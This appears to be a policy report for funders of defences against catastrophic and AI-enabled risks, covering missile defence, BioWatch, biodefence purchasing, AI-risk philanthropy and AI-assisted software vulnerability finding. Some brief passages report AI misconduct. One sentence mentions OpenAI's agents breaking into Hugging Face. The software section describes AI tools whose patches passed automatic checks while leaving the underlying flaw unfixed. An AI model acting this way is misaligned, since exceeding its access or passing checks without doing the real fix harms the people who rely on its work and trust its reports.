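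Supporters of missile defence reply that critics are judging it against the wrong attack. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Defending America*, points out that the United States left the treaty restricting such systems in order to build a limited defence against countries like North Korea. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester has concluded that the ground-based system, with all its sensors working, can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The American Physical Society itself allows that the system may offer some protection against the simplest attacks. (The Missile Defense Agency disputed the society's more pessimistic conclusions when the first edition came out, according to Breaking Defense (2022).)

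A missile defence can be worth having against a lone missile even if it falls short of the near perfection that the society says decisive protection requires. If a warhead would kill a million people, a 50% chance of stopping it would save 500,000 lives in expectation. The United States can also afford to outspend North Korea many times over. But the protection lasts only while North Korea has few missiles and poor decoys, and it has strong reasons to build more missiles and better decoys.

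In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the analyst Tom Karako defends the programme on different grounds, arguing that Golden Dome is partly meant for missiles with conventional warheads, which an enemy could fire without necessarily provoking nuclear retaliation. Each interception of such a missile prevents some damage. In April 2024 Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. About half failed on their own, and Israeli and American defences stopped perhaps 60% to 80% of the rest. This counted as a success because the damage was minimal, but it would have been a catastrophe if even one of the missiles that got through had carried a nuclear warhead.

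### BioWatch

BioWatch samples the air in American cities for signs of a biological attack. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in 2003, and had equipment in 20 cities within 80 days of the president's announcement. By 2015 it had about 600 samplers in more than 30 areas and cost nearly $87 million a year, according to *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

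Each sampler draws air through a filter, usually for a day. Someone then takes the filter to a laboratory, where staff look for the DNA of five dangerous agents. Results arrive 12 to 36 hours after the sampler catches the agent. Treatment may still come in time, since inhaled anthrax often takes several days to cause symptoms and antibiotics can help in the meantime. But the number of lives saved depends on how fast a city can hand out drugs, which DHS doesn't control. An attacker could also choose an agent that isn't one of the five. Newer, pathogen-agnostic methods are meant to close that gap by detecting a pathogen without knowing in advance which one is spreading.

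From 2003 to 2014, BioWatch raised 149 alarms, none of them caused by an attack. Most were set off by a harmless bacterium that lives naturally in many parts of the United States and is related to the one that causes tularaemia. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common it was.

The laboratory tests were quite accurate. If 600 samplers each produce a filter a day, that is about 219,000 filters a year, and there were only about 12 alarms a year, or one for every 18,000 filters. But attacks are much rarer than filters. Even if a real attack came once every 50 years and BioWatch always caught it, there would be about 620 false alarms for each real alarm. A mayor who got an alarm would therefore be reasonable to keep the subway open.

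DHS reduced the false alarms by adopting stricter tests in 2011 and 2012, and after the last change there were no more alarms through 2014. But one of the changes, a stricter threshold for a positive result, also makes the system more likely to miss a real attack, and nobody knows by how much.

DHS officials said that BioWatch could detect any attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. GAO found that they had never worked out how well the equipment would have to perform for this to be true. Because they couldn't release live anthrax over a city, they also had to test the system using harmless substitutes, test chambers and computer models. The National Academies had already concluded in 2011 that DHS had deployed BioWatch without enough testing, and that the chance of a large attack was very uncertain. A funder estimating BioWatch's value would therefore have had no good figure for the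 yearly chance of an attack or for the share of the harm the system would prevent.

Attempts to replace BioWatch went no better. DHS wanted an automatic "laboratory in a box" that would give results in under six hours, but cancelled it in April 2014 after problems in testing and an analysis that DHS concluded didn't justify the cost. The next attempt, Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21), was to combine faster sensors with software that learns what normal air looks like. GAO's *DHS Exploring New Methods to Replace BioWatch* (2021) warned that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can set off such sensors, and that nobody had used this kind of software to detect pathogens in a city. According to Homeland Security Today, a House committee called for ending the replacement effort in 2019, citing tests in which the technology detected stand-ins for dangerous viruses in 8 of 168 attempts.

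DHS later put BD21 on hold, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*. BioWatch has outlasted both replacements. The office that ran it no longer exists, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026), but DHS's *Homeland Security BioWatch Program* (2026) still offered an expected $10 million in grants in spring 2026.

The programme may have had one benefit that the audits don't measure. A former head of the office writes in The Hill that Seattle's BioWatch committee was the only place where the city's health and safety officials met regularly, and that this group was the first to detect COVID-19 in the United States. This is a good argument for holding regular meetings, which cost much less than air samplers.

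### The anthrax letters

BioWatch was a response to the letters containing anthrax spores that somebody posted to American news organisations and two senators in the autumn of 2001. Twenty-two people caught anthrax and five died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

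Part of that evidence was genetic. The spores in the letters included a few mutants, and investigators looked for four of the mutations in about a thousand laboratory samples. The few samples with all four seemed to trace back to a flask Ivins kept. In 2011 the National Academies found this consistent with the flask being the source, but said the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The same mutations might have arisen separately when someone grew a different sample. The Academies did not assess the FBI's other evidence, such as the unusual hours Ivins had spent alone in the laboratory at night.

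The doubt about Ivins has limited importance for a funder. The letters contained the Ames strain, which researchers used mainly to test vaccines and treatments. Even if the FBI named the wrong man, the spores probably came from a laboratory working on defence, or from somebody with access to one.

The attack led to far more of this work. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from under $1 billion in 2001 to several billion a year by the middle of the decade, including Project BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs. Many more laboratories and people began to handle dangerous pathogens. (The FBI suggested that Ivins wanted to revive interest in a struggling vaccine programme. If so, he got what he wanted.)

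Suppose that each person with access to a dangerous pathogen has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of misusing it. With 1,000 such people, the chance of an attack by an insider is about 1% a year. With 10,000, it is nearly 10%. A funder paying for the extra laboratories should count the added risk as a drawback.

Oversight can lower this risk. Laboratories can screen their staff, keep exact inventories and forbid anyone to work alone with the most dangerous agents. Since 2012, American rules have required them to assess a person's suitability before giving access to anthrax bacteria. In the illustration, if screening halved the risk from each person and laboratories cut the number with access from 10,000 to 2,000, the yearly chance would fall back to about 1%, mostly because fewer people had access.

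Rules about staff also do little to prevent accidents. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax spores by mistake for about a decade, because its method of killing them didn't always work. Nobody fell ill as a result.

This history doesn't make biodefence research a mistake, and the money that followed the anthrax letters also helped to develop the first Ebola vaccine. But it is a reason to favour defences that companies can develop without keeping the pathogen, such as better masks and air filters.

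### Warning signs

A funder could have seen most of these problems coming.

- **The opponent can respond cheaply.** This was clear for missile defence by 1999 at the latest, when the intelligence agencies gave their warning about decoys. It helps to ask somebody to spend a week looking for the cheapest way round the defence before paying for it.
- **Real attacks are rare and lookalikes are common.** A few months of sampling ordinary air before the launch of BioWatch would probably have turned up the harmless bacteria. The useful figure is the number of false alarms for each real attack, since a false-alarm rate per test can look excellent and still be far too high.
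- **Nobody has tested the defence under realistic conditions.** Sometimes nobody can, and then determined attempts to break the defence, like those on the quantum-proof ciphers, are a reasonable substitute. Missile defence has less of an excuse. A test with good decoys would cost less than 2% of what the Pentagon plans to spend on the new interceptors.
- **A political deadline comes before the evidence.** Both the missile interceptors and BioWatch went into service on a president's timetable, and in both cases engineers then spent years trying to fix equipment that was already in the field.
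- **The work creates new access to the danger.** This one is easy to miss, because the people who know most about the risk are usually the ones applying for the grant.

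## Choosing how to pay and getting the defence used

Missile defence and BioWatch each had a government ready to pay from the start. Most defences have no obvious buyer, so a funder has to find a way of paying that gets the defence both built and used.

### Why markets underfund defences

When the owner of an office block installs better air cleaning, her tenants catch fewer infections and pass fewer on to people at home or on the train. Suppose the equipment costs $100,000 and prevents $300,000 of illness, but only $60,000 of the saving goes to the owner and her tenants. Even if the tenants paid her everything the cleaner air was worth to them, she would lose $40,000, although society as a whole would gain $200,000.

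Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A repair to a free program that every bank relies on is nearly a public good. Each bank would benefit no matter who paid for the repair, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, applies this reasoning to AI developers. It argues that developers have some incentive to prevent misuse of their models, but that the risk to the public could be far larger than anything they stand to lose. If misuse led to a pandemic, a bankrupt developer couldn't compensate the victims.

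The argument doesn't apply to every defence. Zaremba notes that large companies can spend heavily on securing their own systems, and he expects the OpenAI Foundation to put significant resources into organisations that can't. A grant towards a big bank's own security would mostly replace money the bank would have spent anyway.

Few people buy a defence before the disaster it is meant for, and afterwards it may be too late to develop one. Governments also tend to bargain hard in an emergency. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, American officials threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and the company cut its price to the government from $1.77 a pill to 95 cents. The officials had good reasons, but a company deciding whether to develop the next such drug has to allow for the possibility that the government will force its price down too.

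### Choosing an instrument

Push funding pays for research in advance, whatever the outcome, and suits work whose results nobody can specify yet. Pull funding pays only for a result or a product, which suits a funder who can describe the product precisely but doesn't know how to make it.

| Instrument | When it fits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | The work is exploratory, or everyone will be able to use the result for free | The funder pays for failures and has to pick the right people |
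| Prize | Success is easy to measure and good ideas could come from anywhere | Entrants need other money to compete, and a winning entry may never become a product |
| Advance purchase commitment | The funder can specify the product, and developers can raise money against the promise | Nobody responds if the promise is too small or looks unreliable |
| Focused research organisation | The job needs a full-time team for several years and won't make a profit | Somebody has to maintain the result after the team disbands |
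| Venture investment | Customers will pay for the defence out of their own budgets | The company follows the customers who pay, who may not be the people most at risk |
| Rule that creates demand | The defence already works, but the people who must install it gain little from it | A badly written rule can fix an inferior method in place |

A focused research organisation is a temporary non-profit, run like a start-up, with one technical goal. It typically has tens of millions of dollars to spend over about five years. This model suits projects such as building a large open dataset, which take more engineering than a university laboratory can usually manage and earn a researcher few publications.

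Prizes work best when entries can be tested automatically, as in the AI Cyber Challenge, where the research agency DARPA rewarded software that finds and repairs flaws.

Venture investors can fund a company before it is clear who will buy its product. Red Queen Bio, a start-up that uses AI to design antibody drugs against dangerous pathogens, has raised $36 million, including a $15 million first round led by OpenAI, according to Under30CEO's *Startup Funding News*. Its likely customers are governments and health systems, so its investors are betting that one of them will eventually place a large order.

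Many defences need several instruments, one after another. Public money and an open contest produced the quantum-proof ciphers, and official deadlines are now making organisations adopt them. Years of research funding for sulphur scrubbers achieved little until regulation created customers.

### How large a purchase commitment has to be

A promise to buy has to cover the developer's failures as well as its successes. Suppose, for illustration, that a company must spend $200 million now on a vaccine with a 25% chance of working. Sales would come in five years, and investors want a return of 10% a year. The profit the company needs if it succeeds is

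**$200 million × 1.1⁵ ÷ 0.25 = $1.29 billion**

If the funder wants 100 million doses and each costs $2 to make, the commitment has to be about $1.49 billion, or $15 a dose. If the funder offered only the development and manufacturing costs, $400 million in total, no developer would accept.

The price rises if the company doubts the promise. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that a future government will back out before production starts, it needs $1.81 billion. A binding contract, or money already set aside in a separate account, can therefore save more than it costs.

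The funder could instead give a grant for half of the development cost and also promise to buy the vaccine, which reduces the purchase commitment to about $840 million. If the funder can borrow at 3%, its expected cost, valued at year five, falls from $372 million to $327 million, because its capital is cheaper than the company's. But the funder loses the $100 million grant if the vaccine fails, and the grant gives companies with little faith in their own product more reason to apply.

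### Three attempts to buy vaccines in advance

In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries. Suppliers had to promise to charge no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years. In return, the fund paid them an extra $3.50 a dose for roughly the first fifth of the doses. Each company's share of the fund depended on how much it promised to supply. GSK and Pfizer each first promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the 200 million target, so each qualified for 15% of the money, or $225 million.

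The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that more than 150 million children had received the vaccine, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer had helped develop the idea of such commitments, so he was not a neutral judge. The $1.5 billion works out at about $2,100 per life saved, but this understates the cost, because donors and governments also paid the basic $3.50 and some of the children would have got a vaccine anyway.

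The fund also didn't cause the invention of the first two vaccines, which were already in late development when donors designed the scheme. Wyeth, which Pfizer bought in 2009, had been selling an earlier version of Pfizer's vaccine in the United States since 2000. Médecins Sans Frontières criticised the scheme for subsidising two large companies that already had products. Its main achievement was probably to get factories built and doses delivered to poor countries years sooner. It is weaker evidence that a commitment can lead companies to develop a new vaccine, although a third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, later joined with a cheaper vaccine at $2 a dose.

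Project BioShield, the American biodefence fund, had $5.6 billion to spend over ten years from 2004. Its first big contract was to pay VaxGen $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen was a small company that had never brought a product to market, and it would receive almost nothing until it delivered. The vaccine proved unstable in storage, the company missed its deadlines, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006.

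Paying on delivery protected taxpayers from buying a vaccine that didn't work, but they still lost two years. Paying this way also left VaxGen with little money to solve its problems. Federal auditors later concluded that officials had awarded the contract too early in the vaccine's development. Congress responded by allowing payments at milestones along the way and creating an agency, BARDA, to support products through the expensive late stages of development.

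BioShield did better with smallpox. The older vaccine contains a live virus that can seriously harm people with weak immune systems, so in 2007 the government agreed to pay the Danish company Bavarian Nordic $500 million for 20 million doses of a safer one. Smallpox never came back, but the safer vaccine worked against mpox, a related disease that spread around the world in 2022. In American studies, estimates of the protection from two doses ranged from 66% to 89%.

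In May 2022, however, only about 2,400 doses were available for immediate use. Nearly all of those in the American stockpile had expired, partly because officials were waiting for a freeze-dried version that would last longer. Hundreds of thousands more were in Denmark, some of them held up because American regulators hadn't yet inspected a new production line. A funder who pays for a stockpile also needs a budget for replacing it, which $500 million spent once doesn't provide.

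Operation Warp Speed, which the American government launched in May 2020, used push and pull together on a much larger scale. It committed roughly $18 billion by late 2020 and backed six main Covid vaccines of three types. Moderna received nearly $1 billion for development and then an order worth $1.5 billion. Pfizer took no development money from the programme, but the government promised it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised its vaccine. Companies also began manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

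Backing several candidates makes sense when delay would do great harm. If each of six vaccines had an independent 40% chance of success, there was a 95% chance that at least one would succeed. American regulators authorised two in December 2020 and a third in February 2021, but never authorised two others that had been promised up to $3.3 billion between them. Even so, if we value preventing a death at $10 million, preventing 1,800 deaths would have justified the cost of the whole programme. In January 2021 Covid was killing more than 3,000 Americans a day.

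IFP cites the programme as an example of deliberately accelerating a defence, with a vaccine ready in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed. The programme does not deserve all the credit, because the companies had started work four months before it existed and drew on many years of public research into mRNA and coronaviruses.

Delivery was much slower than development. By the end of December the government had shipped over 12 million doses, but clinics had given fewer than 3 million. State health officials had asked for more than $8 billion for distribution, and states had received about $340 million. The saving was small compared with the price of the vaccines, and it left doses in freezers during the deadliest weeks of the pandemic.

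### Who pays for defences against AI risks

Anyone adding up the money now available for defences against AI risks has to separate pledges from awards, and awards from payments.

The largest pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience together, without saying how much would go to each. It also hadn't said how fast it would spend the money, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). In March 2026 the foundation promised at least $1 billion within the year across all its programmes. It had paid out only about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

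In June 2026 Zaremba wrote that the foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in resilience grants, about half a percent of $25 billion. The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, so not all of the money will go to defences.

The recipients were supposed to be public "soon". On 1 October the OpenAI Foundation's home page still gave the June essay as the programme's latest news and listed no round of resilience grants. The foundation has named recipients of grants for other purposes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced over $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 community non-profits that will share $50 million. The foundation is clearly giving away far more than it used to, but outsiders can't yet tell how much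 has reached anyone working on defences.

OpenAI the company also gives help in kind. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that it has committed $1 billion in AI tools, training and technical aid to protect essential services from cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a separate programme that gives vetted developers and government partners a model built for the life sciences. OpenAI covers the access costs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Free access can be very useful to a small team, but it costs the company less than the list price suggests, and recipients such as water utilities can't use it to hire engineers.

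Anthropic may soon have more to give. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it commits 5% of its shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation reported in WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But the announcement doesn't mention defences. Its main example is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and Anthropic intends to keep its safety research inside the company. The co-founders have separately promised 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

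Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a longer record, having directed more than $8 billion since 2014, mostly to causes other than AI. A copy of its biosecurity page on Longterm Wiki lists over 140 grants worth more than $260 million, starting five years before Covid. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on biosecurity closed in May 2026. Its priorities included clean air and protective equipment, and it had about $10 million to award, according to *Request for Proposals*, Tel Aviv University's notice to its researchers. Calls can shrink after they open. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning carried a notice that the funder was winding down its forecasting fund and expected to support fewer projects than it had announced.

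The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has over £27 million and typically gives between £50,000 and £1 million to a project, as Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports. Research on making AI models do what people intend is safety technology, so most of this money doesn't go to defences. The institute's earlier systemic safety grants came closer to funding defences, with £8.5 million for protecting the society that uses AI. ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, has set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, another programme that is mostly safety technology. It aims to develop mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do in places such as power grids.

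The remaining sources are smaller, but several focus more closely on defence. Buterin's Balvi fund began with about $100 million of his cryptocurrency windfall that an Indian relief charity had returned to him. Entrepreneur First, an investor that backs people before they have founded a company, started a programme in 2024 for founders of defensive companies. The charity Founders Pledge argues in *Building global resilience to AI risks* that donors have neglected resilience in favour of preventing unsafe AI from being released. It also announced a $156,770 grant there to a think tank studying how the American government should detect and respond to AI emergencies.

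A shortage of well-planned projects can hold up spending even when money is plentiful. IFP tries to supply plans through *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposals for science and security projects, including ones on pathogen detection and on hardening free software. In January 2026 IFP called for more proposals. It offered authors $10,000 for each one published, though the project itself would still need another funder. IFP also offered introductions to philanthropic funders and help finding someone to lead the project.

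### Funders who profit from the risk

Much of this money comes from the technology that creates the risk. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) profiles founders and investors who are accelerating AI while paying for research on its harms. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' share prices. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic both go public. Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, one of the groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

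The worry is reasonable because the sums are large. If bad news about safety took 10% off OpenAI's value, the OpenAI Foundation would lose about $13 billion, a hundred times the resilience grants it was finalising in June. The foundation can also appoint OpenAI's board (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). It could use that power to make the company more careful, and in September it added Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, to its own board. But every decision to make OpenAI more careful could shrink the endowment that pays for the foundation's grants.

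How much a funder's interests matter depends on what the money buys. An air filter removes the same particles whoever paid for it, but a report on whether a new model is safe to release is much less useful if its authors depend on the developer for their next grant. A funder's interests can also bias the choice of projects without anyone cheating. A company's foundation may sincerely prefer funding defences that let the company keep selling its models over funding research that supports delaying their release.

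Some funders have tried to distance themselves from the companies. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, moved their stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes India's *Change agents* that this was partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. The move removes their personal gain, but the amount they can give away still rises and falls with Anthropic's value. Selling the stake and buying a broad mix of shares would reduce that dependence.

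Another remedy is to let someone other than the funder choose the projects. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project on the understanding that the British institute would pick the projects as before. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have also pooled money with philanthropists in the AI Safety Fund, which had over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Pooling weakens any single company's influence but does little to counter interests that all the companies share.

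If projects refused money from donors with a conflict of interest, many would now go unfunded, because governments are not ready to pay for the same defences. A sensible compromise is to accept such money readily for equipment and repairs, but to insist on independent or public funding for anyone who judges the companies.

### Whether defences encourage riskier releases

A developer might also point to society's defences as a reason to release a more dangerous model. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers with seat belts and other safety features similarly took more risks, cancelling out the benefit. Later studies mostly found a much smaller effect, but AI developers have more to gain from taking risks than drivers do.

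Weak defences are the easiest for riskier releases to cancel out. If a defence prevents half of the expected losses, the risk has to double to bring losses back to their original level, but if it prevents 20%, a 25% increase is enough. Riskier releases also expose people who never got the defence, so a hospital that hasn't installed it can end up worse off even when average losses fall.

The suspicion is plausible. When OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project, it described "AI resilience" and "iterative deployment", meaning the release of successive models to the public, as essential parts of one approach. It announced its $1 billion for cyberdefence in September 2026 as it launched Astra, its most advanced model. Defenders need help most when new capabilities appear, so the timing doesn't show that the help was an excuse for the launch. But training that has only been promised can't protect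 a utility when the model launches.

Advocates of defences can reply that developers were releasing powerful models long before anyone offered such funding. Open-weight models with similar abilities also follow within months, so withholding defences would leave people exposed whatever the leading companies decided. This reply seems right for funders who have no influence over releases.

 It is weaker for a funder such as the OpenAI Foundation, which can influence both the defence and the release.

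Such a funder could ask that a release depend on defences that people are already using and that testers have tried to break. A developer that cites better patching as a reason to release a model should be able to say what share of hospitals have installed the patches. Pledges, and grants still being finalised, shouldn't count.

### Telling whether the money worked

Disasters are too rare to show whether a grant helped, so funders need to measure preparedness directly. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, published in 2025, proposes indicators of how vulnerable a society is to a risk from AI, how well it could cope with the harm, and how well it can adapt over time. For cyberattacks on hospitals, a funder might track the share of machines running software that no longer gets updates, the number of days a hospital can work without its computers, and how much faster it recovers in each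 year's exercise.

Indicators like these can show where a country is weak, but a better score doesn't prove that a particular grant caused the improvement. Averages can also mislead, because attackers look for the weakest point and an average can hide it. A country that scores nine out of ten on two measures and one out of ten on a third still averages 6.3.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that efforts to build resilience are uneven and largely untested. Funders could add some testing fairly cheaply. Suppose a programme can help only 100 of 200 similar water utilities in its first year. It could choose the 100 by lottery and then hire testers to attack all 200, which would give a fair comparison. If the testers break into 30% of the utilities that got help and 50% of the others, the difference is 20 percentage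 points, with a margin of error of about 13. Counting real disasters over the same year would probably show none in either group.

The lottery shows only how well the help worked against the methods the testers used that year. The funder should repeat the test with people who have studied the defence, and check that the utilities still use it after the grant ends. Deciding beforehand what result would end the programme also helps, because once the results arrive, staff and grantees will have a strong incentive to explain them away.

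## Defending software against AI-assisted attack

Closing a security flaw in a program takes five steps: finding the flaw, confirming it, writing a patch, distributing the patch and installing it on every machine that runs the program. AI has made finding flaws much easier and has helped considerably with confirming them and writing patches. But a machine stays vulnerable until the patch is installed, and AI has helped much less with that step.

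### The AI Cyber Challenge

The research agency DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to see whether software could carry out the first three steps alone. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of free programs, many of which hospitals and other essential services rely on. They wrote most of the flaws for the contest so that they wouldn't be in the AI models' training data. Each team's system then worked for about 143 hours without human intervention, on a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. A patch earned up to six points, and demonstrating that a flaw existed earned up to two. Late or inaccurate answers lost points.

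DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The average patch took 45 minutes. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted, of which DARPA counted 18, with 11 patched. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the final, counts 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

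DARPA's figure of about $152 is the cost per task, not per repaired flaw. A "task" could be a demonstration of a flaw, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's warning, or a correct matching of these. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws they patched. A single good system would have cost less, because seven teams were all searching the same programs.

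Zhang and colleagues include researchers from Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, Team Atlanta, but they are fairly sober about the results. Under laboratory conditions, an older method called fuzzing, which feeds a program semi-random input until it crashes, found 34 of the 63 flaws. The finalists found 22 that fuzzing missed, so AI added a lot. Team Atlanta finished nearly 80% ahead of the second-placed team, mainly because its system ran for the whole final, while the systems in second and third place stopped partway through.

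Their most useful finding for a funder is that passing automatic tests is not enough to show that a patch is good. They gave two simple AI tools proof of each flaw and asked for a fix. One tool produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected 20 of them. The other did so for 57 flaws, and reviewers rejected 26. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and one made an image library get colours wrong at the edges of pictures. Among the finalists, the top two teams' patches were right about four times in five, and two other teams' patches were right less than a third of the time. The simple tools ran on a model from early 2025, and newer models probably do better.

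### Finding flaws has become cheap

By their own figures, AI developers have since taken the discovery of flaws much further. Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that searches for flaws, found one in the database engine SQLite that human reviewers had missed, and SQLite's developers fixed it before release (Murphy and Stone, 2025, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*). In July 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. CodeMender, which Google announced that October, also writes patches. Google said it had contributed 72 fixes to free software in six months, with a person reviewing each one.

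In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

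Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 free programs itself and flagged 6,202 possible serious flaws. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real. About 30% of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated.

OpenAI runs Daybreak, a similar programme for defenders. OpenAI's most detailed recent result comes from a scan of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. In October 2026, an unreleased model flagged 2,300 possible flaws and reproduced 1,700 of them for about $1.2 million, according to the 6 November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). That is roughly $700 per reproduced flaw. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal for rewriting risky code, assumes that fixing a flaw costs $3,000. At that price, fixing all 1,700 would cost $5.1 million, more than four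 times as much as finding them.

### Confirming and repairing them has not

By May 2026, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of free software, who had patched 75 of them. Some overloaded maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic pointed out that it was still early, since developers customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had good reason to withhold them, because details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but the secrecy also meant that nobody could check its claims.

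By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws.

| Flaws | Number | Patched | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted in the AI Cyber Challenge final | 63 | 43 | 68% |
| Real ones found during the final | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| Serious ones Anthropic had reported by May 2026 | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| All those Anthropic had reported by November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

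The share of reported vulnerabilities that had been patched did not rise in those five months, although the 90 days had passed for everything reported by May. This is partly because many of the later reports were recent.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is much harsher. It compares 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger with all 37,966 of its findings, a fix rate of 0.6%. That comparison is unfair, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about yet. The figure of 217 is also probably too low, since VulnCheck has tracked 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. But VulnCheck did find a worrying trend. Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger and only 15 fixes.

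VulnCheck also argues that the danger is overstated, since it knows of attacks using only two of the 442 flaws. This is weak evidence, because attackers use very few flaws in any case and should seldom get the chance to use one that a defender patched first.

More than 1,600 of Anthropic's findings were duplicates. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have also seen other researchers independently find flaws that AI tools had already found. This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's suggestion that automated searches overlap more than human ones. Overlap helps a defender who has already fixed the flaw, but it makes slow repairs more dangerous, because an attacker's tool may well find the same flaw. OpenSSH now plans to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

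According to Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the company's normal policy is to have a person confirm each finding, attach a draft patch if it has one, and agree on a pace with the maintainer. In October it launched an opt-in service that leaves more of the checking to the projects. The early results from curl, a program that transfers data across the internet, were poor. Its maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports, accepted six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Curl is unusually well tested, so other projects may do better, but volunteers who have to reject three reports for every flaw they fix may stop reading them.

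Companies fix flaws faster when the code is their own. Customers of another Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a model that was already public. Early access to Mythos was therefore probably most useful to organisations like Mozilla, which employ people who can act on the findings. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and health care, and promised to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and open-weight models tend to follow the best closed ones within months. Defenders could easily lose this short head start while known flaws wait to be fixed.

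### The gap between a patch and an attack

A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so they try to exploit it before users install the patch, and they are getting faster. Anthropic cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. A simulation can't show how a model would fare against a real company's security staff. But according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Google reported in November 2026 that at least one real attack operation no longer needed a human to turn a new patch into a working attack.

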